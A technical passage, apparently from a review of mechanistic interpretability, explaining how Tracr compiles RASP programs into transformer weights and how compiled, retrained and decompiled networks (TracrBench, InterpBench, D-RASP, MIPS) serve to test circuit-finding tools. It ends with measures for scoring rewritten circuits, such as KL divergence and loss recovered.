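Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers. A transformer alternates between attention and neuron layers and starts with attention, but this program needs a neuron layer first, because the head can't average `is_x` before the network has computed it. The first attention layer therefore does nothing. The neuron layer after it computes `is_x`, the second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`, and the last neuron layer does nothing. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard optimisation problem in general, so Tracr uses rules of thumb, which give a correct arrangement but not always the shortest. Blocks that don't depend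 on one another share a layer, so a program that computes separate fractions for opening and closing brackets needs no more layers than the one for x.

Finally, Tracr splits the QK and OV matrices into the query, key, value and output weights of a standard transformer. The finished network for "xacx" has a residual stream of 14 coordinates. Twelve contain the input (tokens, positions and a constant that is always 1), and the other two contain `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

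### The QK matrix in numbers

Write $p_i$ for the coordinate of position *i*, *c* for the constant and *s* for the start token, which Tracr places before every text. The QK matrix for `prevs` is

$$W_Q^T W_K = 100\left(\sum_{j \le i} p_i\, p_j^T + \tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, s^T\right)$$

For a text of four tokens, the relevant part of the matrix looks like this. Its rows are query coordinates and its columns are key coordinates.

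| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The c in "xacx" is at position 2, and its vector also contains the constant, so its scores are the sum of the rows for position 2 and the constant. That gives 100 for each of the first three letters, 0 for the last x and 50 for the start token. After the softmax, the first three letters each get a third of the attention, and the start token gets less than 10⁻²¹. The OV matrix contains a single 1, which maps `is_x` to the `frac_prevs` coordinate, so the head writes (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1/3, there.

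The factor of 100 serves the same purpose as Vogel's 1024. The start token's score of 50 is halfway between the scores of selected and unselected tokens. If a selector picks nothing, every other token scores 0 and the start token gets all the attention. Its value is 0, which reproduces RASP's default. The start token serves the same purpose in the induction circuit.

Raising the 50 to 100 gives Tracr a way to count. The start token then always gets the same share as each selected token, so if a position selects *w* tokens, the start token's share is

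$$a = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w = \frac{1}{a} - 1$$

The head writes this share to the residual stream, and the next neuron layer converts it into *w*. With three selected tokens, the share is 1/4 and the neurons output 3. In RASP, this operation is `selector_width`. Tracr's sorting program uses it to count how many tokens are smaller than each token. For 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0 and 1. Each count is the token's place in the sorted list, counting from 0, and a second head moves the token there.

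### What Tracr can't express

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had described, after adapting a few. In all of those tasks, every input has one definite output. But a language model outputs probabilities, and many of its circuits make some tokens a little more likely and others less. The constant γ in the induction circuit, which sets how strongly the copied token overrides other predictions, has no counterpart in RASP. A RASP selector also can't give one position twice as much weight as another, so it can't describe a head that attends mostly to the previous token and slightly to the one before that.

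Selectors are also hard to combine. To select pairs that meet two conditions, one can add the two matrices, which gives a score of 2 to pairs that meet both and at most 1 to all others, and set the start token's score to 1.5. The same sum fails for selecting pairs that meet either condition, because pairs that meet both score 2 and pairs that meet only one score 1. After the scores are multiplied by 100, the softmax gives practically all the attention to the pairs that meet both. Lindner and colleagues proved that no matrix can correctly select pairs that meet either condition except in special cases. The programmer can avoid the problem by combining the variables into one before the comparison, but two variables with ten values each then become one variable with a hundred.

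Tracr uses space inefficiently even without such combinations. It reserves separate coordinates for each variable through the whole network, though only one layer may use them. Trained networks reuse coordinates and store features in superposition. Like Vogel's, Tracr's networks have no layer normalisation, and they contain idle layers like the two in the example.

Lindner and colleagues expected a more sophisticated compiler to overcome most of these limits, but they did not expect anyone to compile a complete language model.

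### Compressing compiled networks

To make compiled networks more like trained ones, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer coordinates. For the 14-coordinate `frac_prevs` network, they froze all the weights and trained a single matrix to do the compression. The network applies this matrix whenever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original's final output and its output at every layer.

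Six coordinates were enough to do the task essentially as well as the original. The researchers could tell which variables survived because they knew what every original coordinate meant. In a version with eight coordinates, the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own directions. The tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the program treats them alike. The positions overlapped, as the theory of superposition predicts for features that never occur together. `is_x` and the token x partly shared a direction because they contain nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did not keep the useful variables and drop the useless ones in this way.

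For the sorting program, by contrast, the compressed network's layers did not produce the same outputs as the compiled network's, even though it sorted almost perfectly. The average cosine similarity between their outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The mismatch came from how the networks store each token's place in the sorted list. The compiled network uses a separate coordinate for every place, while the compressed network appeared to use a single number.

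This happened even though the training penalised every difference between the layers of the two networks. Lindner and colleagues noticed the change because they could compare the result with the compiled network, and a network trained from scratch has no such reference. They called it a setback for the compiler, because compression made the coordinate labels inaccurate, but also a chance to learn which encodings networks tend to use.

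### Later compilers

Tracr's lookup tables grow very quickly as variables are added. To check whether five letters, each stored as its own variable, spell one of 1,000 words, a table needs a neuron for every combination of letters, which is 26⁵ or about 11.9 million. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) instead compiles a list of rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this", so the same check takes 1,000 rules. The paper includes a program for SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions in its neuron layers and gets every example right.

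ALTA also allows loops. It compiles to transformers that use the same weights in every layer, so each extra pass through a loop runs one more layer. One ALTA program finds whether the input has an even or odd number of ones. Each position has a bit, which starts as the input, and a flag for whether the bit is final. Only the first position's flag is set at the start. In every layer, if a position's bit is not final but its left neighbour's is, the position flips its bit if the neighbour's bit is 1, and then sets its flag. For the input 1, 0, 1, the bits become 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last bit is 0, so the number of ones is even.

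Shaw and colleagues used this task, known as parity, to compare the algorithms a transformer learns with those it can run. Another of their programs counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd or even. Both programs compile to networks that are always right. They also trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 20 digits and tested them on sequences of 21 to 40 digits. The trained networks did well on these longer sequences only if the number of ones was no higher than in training. Deleting the rules that the training examples never use makes the counting program fail in the same way, because those examples never contain more than 20 ones.

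The step-by-step program would have worked at any length if the network had learned it. It needs only 7 rules after such pruning, compared with 31 for counting, so training did not find the algorithm with the fewest rules. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour better fits the program with the fewest layers. They found something similar on SCAN, where their program can take 512 layers and transformers trained on the same examples generalised poorly however many layers they had.

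ALTA keeps some of Tracr's limits, including all-or-nothing attention and the lack of layer normalisation. Another language, PSL, targets transformers that generate text one token at a time. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) bases PSL on production systems, lists of if-then rules from cognitive science. According to *Tracr-Injection* (2025), PSL can express any computation, unlike RASP.

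The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) treats "neural compilation", the translation of programs into a network's parameters, as a separate research direction. Some of this work now concerns existing language models. *Tracr-Injection* describes training a pretrained model, layer by layer, to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr network. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) writes exact circuits into pretrained models by formula, without training, and fewer than 0.06% of the compiled weights are nonzero. The paper also lists the assumptions of RASP and Tracr that fail in today's models. Tracr relies on bias terms in the neuron layers, position codes in the residual stream and an unnormalised residual stream, whereas many current models have neuron layers without biases, rotary position codes and normalisation before each layer.

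Both projects give a model an algorithm that somebody chose. In the drop-in test, the compiled part instead has to replace something the model learned itself. Lindner and colleagues proposed this use in 2023. They suggested adapting Tracr to compile single components, substituting them for the originals in trained models, and gradually building a library of programs that describe what networks learn. This requires a program for each component. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts such programs from small trained transformers.

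### Compiled networks as answer keys

Researchers also use compilers to test interpretability tools, and this second use has so far attracted at least as much work as the first. Many of these tools search a trained network for the parts that do a particular job, but nobody knows which parts those are, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has found them. For a compiled network, researchers can check the tool's findings against the program. Lindner and colleagues compared the usual practice, which lacks this check, to inventing a microscope without ever being able to look at something familiar.

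ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) was one of the first tools tested this way. It takes a network's connections one at a time, replaces the value passing along each with the value from a different input, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining connections form the circuit. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on Tracr networks and on circuits that people had found by hand in trained models. Neither ACDC nor an older method, Subnetwork Probing, was clearly better. The comparison covered only a few tasks, and the hand-found circuits used as the answer key may have been incomplete.

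Building a larger set of test networks requires many RASP programs, which are awkward to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) chose 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each item in a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd, and had a version of GPT-4 write the programs. Only 49 were correct, so they wrote the other 72 by hand. The programs range from a handful of RASP operations to 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters.

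Thurnherr and Scheurer used 20 programs as examples and measured how well several models could write the other 101. An answer counted only if it compiled and both the program and the compiled transformer gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had five attempts at each program and got 57 right, mostly the easy ones. It wrote correct Python for 96% of the same tasks, so its difficulty was with RASP rather than the algorithms. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected models to get better at this, and by 2026 Mehta and colleagues' agents could write transformer weights without a compiler.

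### What unnatural weights do to the tests

Compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Most are exactly zero, each feature has its own coordinate instead of being in superposition, and most of the network's capacity is unused. A tool can therefore do well on compiled models and still fail on trained ones. If a head outside the circuit outputs zero, removing it has no effect, so any method that tests for an effect will correctly exclude it. In a trained network every head outputs something, so the tool has to distinguish the outputs that matter from those that don't.

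Thurnherr and Scheurer concluded that the TracrBench networks are suitable for testing tools but not for developing them. A method that works on trained networks should also work on the simpler compiled ones, so failing on TracrBench is evidence against a method, but passing shows little. Lindner and colleagues agreed that passing is only a minimum requirement, but they were less sure that failing counts against a method, because some methods might depend on properties that only real models have. Sparse autoencoders are a plausible example, since they separate features in superposition and Tracr networks have no superposition.

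Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to keep the known mechanism of a compiled network without its unnatural weights. They trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs, using a method that makes both the network's internal computation and its output follow the program. For example, when the input to the `frac_prevs` program is "xacx", they replace the output of the neuron layer that should compute `is_x` with that layer's output for "aaaa". In the program, this swap sets `is_x` to 0 everywhere, so the answer becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives that answer too.

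Earlier researchers had already trained networks this way, but Gupta and colleagues found that the method did not constrain the parts of the network that have no role in the program. When they tested networks trained with it, some of those parts affected the output. They therefore added a second requirement, that swapping the output of a part outside the circuit must not change the answer, which for "xacx" is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. They gave the networks up to four heads per layer, so that some would be spare, and trained until both requirements held in every validation example.

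InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, 59 of them from TracrBench, and the last follows a simplified version of a circuit found in the language model GPT-2. For `frac_prevs`, the weights in the neuron layer have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained transformer, whereas the Tracr weights do not. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on compiled, retrained and ordinary networks for eleven tasks, disabled whatever ACDC rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. The retrained networks' results were closer to the ordinary networks' results than the compiled networks' were. The circuits in the retrained networks also seemed harder to find.

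They compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks, scoring each by how well it ranked the connections in the true circuit above the others. The earlier comparison had given no reason to prefer ACDC to Subnetwork Probing, but this time ACDC clearly did better. The effect size was 0.74, meaning a randomly chosen ACDC score would be the higher one about three times out of four. Edge Attribution Patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly. A refined version that averages gradients over several intermediate points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

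However, Gupta and colleagues found that the retrained networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until both requirements held perfectly. This could explain why two of the methods that rely on gradients did worse. If so, part of ACDC's lead would come from how InterpBench was made. A tool may therefore behave differently on these networks than on ordinary ones, even though their weights look natural.

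Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits they use as an answer key may not be entirely true either. The networks' answers changed when they set the output of parts outside the circuit to zero, instead of swapping in values from another input. Their training allows a part outside the circuit to add the same constant to every answer, so removing that part changes the answers. They mention that many researchers distrust zeroing parts out anyway. The networks are also small, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues see them as an easy case, and think a method that fails on them is unlikely to give faithful results on a large language model.

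The same networks can also help to test methods that compare mechanisms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count. They used the technique of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 retrained versions of each, all at least 96% accurate, and tried to tell from the networks' internal activity which ones shared a program. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, was high for versions of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They then used the score on language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, where they could only compare it with what others had concluded about the models' circuits.

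*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two Tracr programs that both detect an a followed by a b. The two compiled networks give the same answers at all 98 positions of the 30 possible texts of up to four letters, so their answers on these texts can't tell them apart. At the components it examined inside the networks, the paper's measure of internal mechanism ranked the features the compiler had used above 500 random alternatives per program. At the components that produce the final output, all 500 alternatives did as well as the compiler's features.

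## Recovering a program from trained weights and running it in their place

A compiler turns a person's program into weights, whereas Huang and colleagues' method extracts a program from a transformer trained in the ordinary way. The program is in a dialect of RASP, and the method runs it to check whether it gives the same answers as the network. Researchers don't have to guess the algorithm first, but the method reads every weight, which relaxes the clean-room condition. The program could also be just a copy of the network in another notation, so how much it explains depends on how much of that copy the method can discard or replace.

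### A language that can describe any attention head

The dialect is called D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which mark each position's token and place in the text with a one-hot vector. It builds everything else with RASP's three operations, in altered form, and a fourth for the output:

- `select` gives every pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. If $v_q$ is the query variable and $v_k$ the key variable, position *i* gives position *s* the score $v_q(i)^T A\, v_k(s)$, where *A* is a matrix written into the program.
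- `aggregate` adds up one or more sets of scores, applies the softmax, and gives each position the weighted average of a variable over itself and all earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` works as in RASP.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The program adds up these scores to make its prediction.

Because D-RASP keeps the softmax, it can describe heads that attend unevenly, which RASP can't. But it also lets *A* be any table of numbers and the elementwise function be a whole neural network, so a five-line program can still contain a lot that nobody understands.

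### An exact translation that explains nothing

In the first attention layer, each position's vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. If *E* and *P* are the matrices of these embeddings, a head's score for a pair of positions contains four terms, with the matrices

$$E^T W_Q^T W_K E, \quad E^T W_Q^T W_K P, \quad P^T W_Q^T W_K E, \quad P^T W_Q^T W_K P$$

Each becomes one `select`. The second, for example, has a row for every token and a column for every position, so a reader can look up how strongly each token attends to each position. The arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream cancel out, as they do in the matrix products that Elhage and colleagues compare. The head then averages `token` and `pos` separately, which creates two new variables. Later layers treat all existing variables in the same way.

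This works only if the network processes a sum by processing its parts and adding the results. Layer normalisation breaks the rule, because it divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that fixed numbers can stand in for the division:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

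They prove that if this replacement is exact, the translated program has exactly the same outputs as the network. To motivate the assumption, they cite work from 2025 that found language models can learn to do without the division with little loss in performance. In their own experiments, the assumption held approximately for some networks and failed for others.

The exact translation is still only a copy, because every matrix in it is a product of trained weights. It also becomes enormous as layers are added. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes an averaged copy of every variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the neuron layer into one function per variable then doubles that number. The two starting variables become 20 after one layer and 2,000 after three. Each head in the fourth layer needs a `select` for every pair of the 2,000, or four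 million. The complete translation has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one.

### From sixteen million lines to three

To shorten the program, the method trains a gate on each connection that either lets the real value through or substitutes a constant. It also trains the constants to minimise the damage from each substitution. The training rewards closeness to the original network's output probabilities and penalises the number of open gates. To avoid writing out the full program's millions of lines, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole heads and neuron layers, then split the remaining connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual pairs of queries and keys.

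The next step tries to replace the remaining parts with primitives from a library that the researchers wrote. For attention, these include the identity matrix, which selects positions with the same token, and a shifted identity, which selects the previous position. Their entries are multiplied by 10,000, for the same reason that Tracr uses 100. For neuron layers, the primitives include a function that returns its input unchanged and one that keeps only the largest entry. The method keeps a replacement if the program still matches the network nearly as often as before. Where no primitive fits, it pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers.

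These swaps rewrite the trained weights rather than copy them. A trained matrix that makes a head attend to matching tokens may have thousands of uneven entries, and the identity matrix that replaces it contains none of them. The method still uses the trained network to choose the identity matrix, but the entries come from a person's idea of what a head might do.

For finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 56-line and the 16-million-line programs both shrink to these three lines, leaving out a special rule for markers:

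```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so each position attends equally to every token up to and including itself and computes each token's share of that sequence. For "bab" between a start marker and a separator, the share of a is 0.2 and the share of b is 0.4. The second line multiplies the shares by 10,000, so a scores 2,000, b scores 4,000, and the program predicts b.

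Those three lines are enough to write this network by hand, but they don't show that the rest of the four-layer network does nothing. It might count the letters several times, and pruning would keep only one copy. The program does not depend on the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues trained ten one-layer networks from different ones, and pruning gave seven different circuits, but after the swaps all ten had the same program.

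### An induction circuit that nobody wrote

One task was to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. The network had two layers with one head each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. These are the central lines of its program, again without the rules for markers:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
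```

This is the shifted-key induction circuit. The first two lines are the previous-token head, and the last two are the induction head. Every operation in the circuit became a primitive.

A harder version allows repeated tokens but no repeated pairs, so the network has to match two tokens at once. After 3,300 training steps, one network did this by adding two comparisons. It compared the current token with each earlier position's predecessor, and the previous token with the one two places before that position. A person extending the hand-written circuit to longer matches would add the same third head. By the end of training, the network's program was different. Its neuron layer combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a single comparison did the matching. Both versions correctly copied more than 99% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens, so their scores did not show that the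 method had changed.

### What decompiled and what did not

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, one to four heads per layer and 16 to 256 dimensions on eleven algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. They measured match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They considered a decompilation successful if some program reached 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense, and they kept the shortest such program. The table shows some of the algorithmic results, with match accuracy measured after the swaps.

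| Task | Layers, heads, dimensions | Network correct, up to 50 tokens | Network correct, 101–150 tokens | Program's match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4, 256 | 100% | 98.4% | 99% |
| Most frequent letter | 4, 4, 256 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sort numbers | 1, 1, 256 | 97.8% | 100% | 90% |
| Count from one number to another | 1, 4, 256 | 100% | 94.8% | 92% |
| Same, higher learning rate | 1, 4, 256 | 100% | 0% | failed |
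| Copy, no repeated token | 2, 1, 64 | 100% | 99.1% | 94% |
| Copy, no repeated token | 4, 4, 256 | 100% | 0% | failed |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 2, 2, 16 | 100% | 91.7% | 80% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4, 1, 64 | 100% | 97.9% | 97% |
| Odd or even number of ones | 4, 4, 256 | 93.9% | 63.2% | failed |
| Binary addition | 4, 2, 64 | 50.0% | 0% | failed |

The program with 80% counts as a success because it reached 92% before the swaps. It has about twenty lines, some of which cancel each other out, while the four-layer network for the same task gave a seven-line program that is easy to follow. A counting program also dropped, from 94% to 86%. Where accuracy drops like this, the tidier program describes the network less accurately. On average, match accuracy stayed at 95% after the swaps.

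Many programs are shorter but not fully explained. Primitives replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the neuron-layer operations. The program for sorting has five lines, but its attention matrix and elementwise function come from training. Huang and colleagues saw from the matrix that each number attends most to the numbers slightly above it. They fed sample inputs to the function and saw that it picks out the largest entry, or ends the list when no entry stands out. This is a plausible theory of how the network sorts, but to pass the original test, someone would have to write a matrix and a function from that theory and run them.

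The program for brackets nested up to four deep is in a similar position. Attention gives it the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The marker always occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit for turning the others back into counts. Another opening bracket is allowed only if

$$f_{\text{open}} - f_{\text{close}} < 4 f_{\text{start}}$$

where *f* is a token's share. Huang and colleagues worked out the inequality from sample inputs, and the running program still uses the trained neurons.

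### Why some networks would not decompile

In the main comparison on algorithmic tasks, the method worked on every network that got at least 90% right on the longest inputs and on none of the others. Huang and colleagues had expected this because of a conjecture that transformers trained on short inputs also handle long ones if a short RASP program solves the task. A network that fails on long inputs may have learned tricks that depend on the input lengths it saw in training, so there may be no short program to find.

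Most failures came at the first step, when replacing the division in layer normalisation with fixed numbers changed the network's answers. Even with the normalisation left in place, most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections. One copying network could not be decompiled 1,400 steps into training, even though it got 99.9% right at the trained lengths and 81% at the longest ones, but it could be decompiled once training had finished.

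Part of this could be an artefact of requiring the programs to match the networks on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including inputs where a network's answers were wrong and perhaps erratic. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect at the trained lengths but failed beyond them, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. Three of the six now decompiled. The match stayed near zero for the other three, so their workings were tangled even where their answers were right. The three new programs don't match their networks on longer inputs, so they don't explain why the networks fail there.

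The link between decompiling and generalising to long inputs is also looser than the main comparison suggests. In the experiment with ten starting points per task, two networks for the interleaved votes decompiled although none of the ten generalised, and at least three generalising networks for copying with repeated tokens did not decompile. The method succeeded on nine of the 14 formal languages on which a network generalised, but three of those nine are nearly trivial. For strings of only ones, the whole program is a constant, and for two other languages it is a table from the current token to the allowed next ones. The networks for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep decompiled, but the one for brackets nested three deep did not. That network probably also has a simple procedure for counting brackets, but relies on layer normalisation in a way that the method can't describe. A failed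 decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no simple algorithm.

### Networks trained to become code

Ordinary networks are hard to turn into programs because nothing forces them to be simple. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided this problem by restricting the network before training. Their transformer's residual stream is a set of named variables. Each head reads one variable for its query, one for its key and one for its value, and writes its result to a new variable. Most heads match each query value with exactly one key value and read from the closest matching position. Other heads count matches, and the neuron layers are lookup tables.

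Training by small adjustments can't work directly on such all-or-nothing choices. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained probabilities over the options, gradually sharpened them, and finally took the most likely option for each choice. A fixed procedure then converts the final network into Python code that does exactly the same thing. They report that these networks performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size.

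One network learned to read a list of letters paired with numbers and, when a letter appeared again, give the number that had followed it before. Its code is another induction circuit, but the first head's rule is a list of cases, where a person would have written "the previous position". Position 4 reads position 3, position 5 reads position 4, and so on, but position 9 reads position 0. The code doesn't show whether this exception is a mistake or whether position 9 never matters.

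Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained these networks on nine tasks and counted complete correct answers, whereas earlier reports had counted correct tokens. Under this stricter measure, accuracy fell from 82.89% to 16.45% on ranking tokens by frequency and from 75.12% to 2.73% on addition. Sharpening the choices can also greatly reduce accuracy. Midway through training, one addition network got 90.50% of its answers right, while the program extracted at that point got 14.16%.

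Readable code did help with a network that counts how often each value occurs. The network scored 100% on the test sample, but a program that searches for counterexamples found that it outputs six when the input is seven copies of 4. The code showed that the network counts to seven correctly but has no label for seven, because no training example required one. The missing label did not explain every error, since a similar network also got inputs wrong on which the answer was six. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. All five were correct on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

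The frequency-ranking network shows that code can be readable and still not be understood. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the network gives 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error to one variable, which correctly counts four 4s. Without that variable, 3 would take second place, scoring 15.894 against 15.797 for 4. The count lowers the score of 3 by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445, so the network puts 4 second. After they changed the training examples and enlarged the network, it answered 4, 1, 1, and another correct count caused the error. They can explain each of these answers to three decimal places, but they say they have not recovered the ranking algorithm. The final step adds many variables with trained weights, and nobody has found a simpler description of that sum.

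Others have since tried to improve on the design. Huang and colleagues mention *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) and *Weights to Code* (2026), which both train modified transformers that are easier to convert into symbols. Lee and colleagues tried training changes, including some from *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, and got mixed results that were inconsistent across starting points. All these networks show that a task can be learned in a readable form, but not how an ordinary transformer does it.

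### Python from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, started from networks without such restrictions, but from much simpler ones. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a short vector that it updates at every step. Their method, MIPS, looks for a pattern in the values the state takes. If these fall into separate clusters or onto a regular grid, MIPS can label them with whole numbers or bits. The network can then be written as a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for formulas that fit the table.

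*Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024) gives binary addition as an example. The hidden states form four clusters, which correspond to the four combinations of two bits, the output digit and the carry. The recovered program adds the two input digits and the carry, outputs the last digit of the total, and carries a 1 if the total is 2 or 3. The software found this method, which is the one taught at school, without being programmed to look for it.

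The hidden state's coordinates, like the residual stream's, are arbitrary, so MIPS chooses convenient ones. For a network that adds up the last five inputs, Liao shows the code with and without this step. With it, the formulas have fewer terms and every variable is an integer.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks can learn, and it produced working Python for 32. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks when asked for a program, but it missed 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 wrote its programs without seeing any network, whereas MIPS derived its programs from the networks' states, so the comparison mixes two different achievements. It is also little evidence about today's models. On the 30 tasks it failed, MIPS could not recover a program even though a network had learned the task. It succeeded only on networks whose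 states are nearly discrete, a condition that suits addition with carries better than most of what neural networks do.

### Learning to decompile

A last approach is to train a second network to decompile the first. Because Tracr turns any suitable program into weights, researchers can generate as many pairs of programs and weights as they like and train a model to recover the program from the weights. Huang and colleagues cite three such attempts on Tracr networks, *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023), *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) and *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (Langosco and colleagues, 2024).

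As with other interpretability tools, success on compiled networks is weak evidence of success on trained ones. A decompiler trained only on weights compiled by Tracr could return a simple but wrong program for a network that learned its own algorithm. One would have to run the program against the network, as Huang and colleagues do, to find out whether it was a correct explanation.

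## Scoring a rewritten circuit against the original

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. One check they recommend is building replacement parts by hand, with curve detectors as their example. Whether a replacement passes depends on the measure used to compare it with the original, and this section starts with the comparisons that are easiest to pass.

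### Accuracy and agreement

Task accuracy catches obvious mistakes, but it doesn't measure how closely the rewrite matches the original network. A rewrite that is clearly more accurate than the original is a poor imitation of it.

To measure agreement, the judge runs both networks on the same inputs and counts how often they give the same answer. If each picks the right one of two answers 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%. So they agree on 82% of inputs even if they share nothing but their accuracy, and an agreement of 91% is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Reaching a fixed threshold, such as the 90% that Huang and colleagues chose, is therefore stronger evidence on some tasks than on others. Counting how often the rewrite repeats the original's mistakes is more informative.

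Two networks can also agree on the likeliest answer and differ in how sure they are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses to score circuits, picks this up:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the original gives to answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) is the rewrite's. The divergence is 0 only if all the probabilities match. If the original gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9 and the rewrite gives it 0.6, they agree on the more likely answer, but the divergence is 0.23. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that two networks with a divergence of 0 can still use different algorithms.

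### Activity inside the network

The judge can then compare the parts one by one. For a neuron, the usual tool is a tuning curve, a plot of its response as one property of the input varies, such as the orientation of a line. For an attention head, the judge can compare attention patterns. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this, which is 0 for identical patterns and largest when two patterns never attend to the same position.

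Some measures give high scores to inaccurate rewrites. If a neuron outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four inputs and its rewrite outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6, their correlation is 1, although later layers would receive twice the usual input from it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) divides the squared error by the error from always guessing the average. By that measure the doubled neuron scores 14/5, or 2.8, which is worse than the score of 1 for always guessing the average. Accuracy can also be misleading for neurons that seldom fire. InceptionV1's neuron 3b:379 fires on about 11% of image patches, so a rewrite that never fires is right about whether the neuron fires on about 89% of them.

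A small average error can still matter a lot if it falls on features that the rest of the network uses. Checking this requires putting the rewritten circuit into the network.

### The drop-in test and loss recovered

The drop-in test takes three runs on the same inputs: one with the original network, one with the part ablated and one with the rewrite in its place. The judge records the average loss each time and works out the loss recovered:

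$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rewrite}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The score comes from work on sparse autoencoders, where researchers replace a layer's activity with an autoencoder's approximation of it. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), ablating the layer by setting its output to zero scores 0%, and a perfect copy scores 100%. A rewrite can score below 0% if it harms the network more than the ablation does, or above 100% if it improves on the original.

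If the original network's loss is 2.0, the ablated network's is 3.0 and the rewrite's is 2.2, the rewrite recovers 0.8 of a possible 1.0, or 80%. If a gentler ablation raised the loss only to 2.5, the same rewrite would recover 0.3 of a possible 0.5, or 60%.

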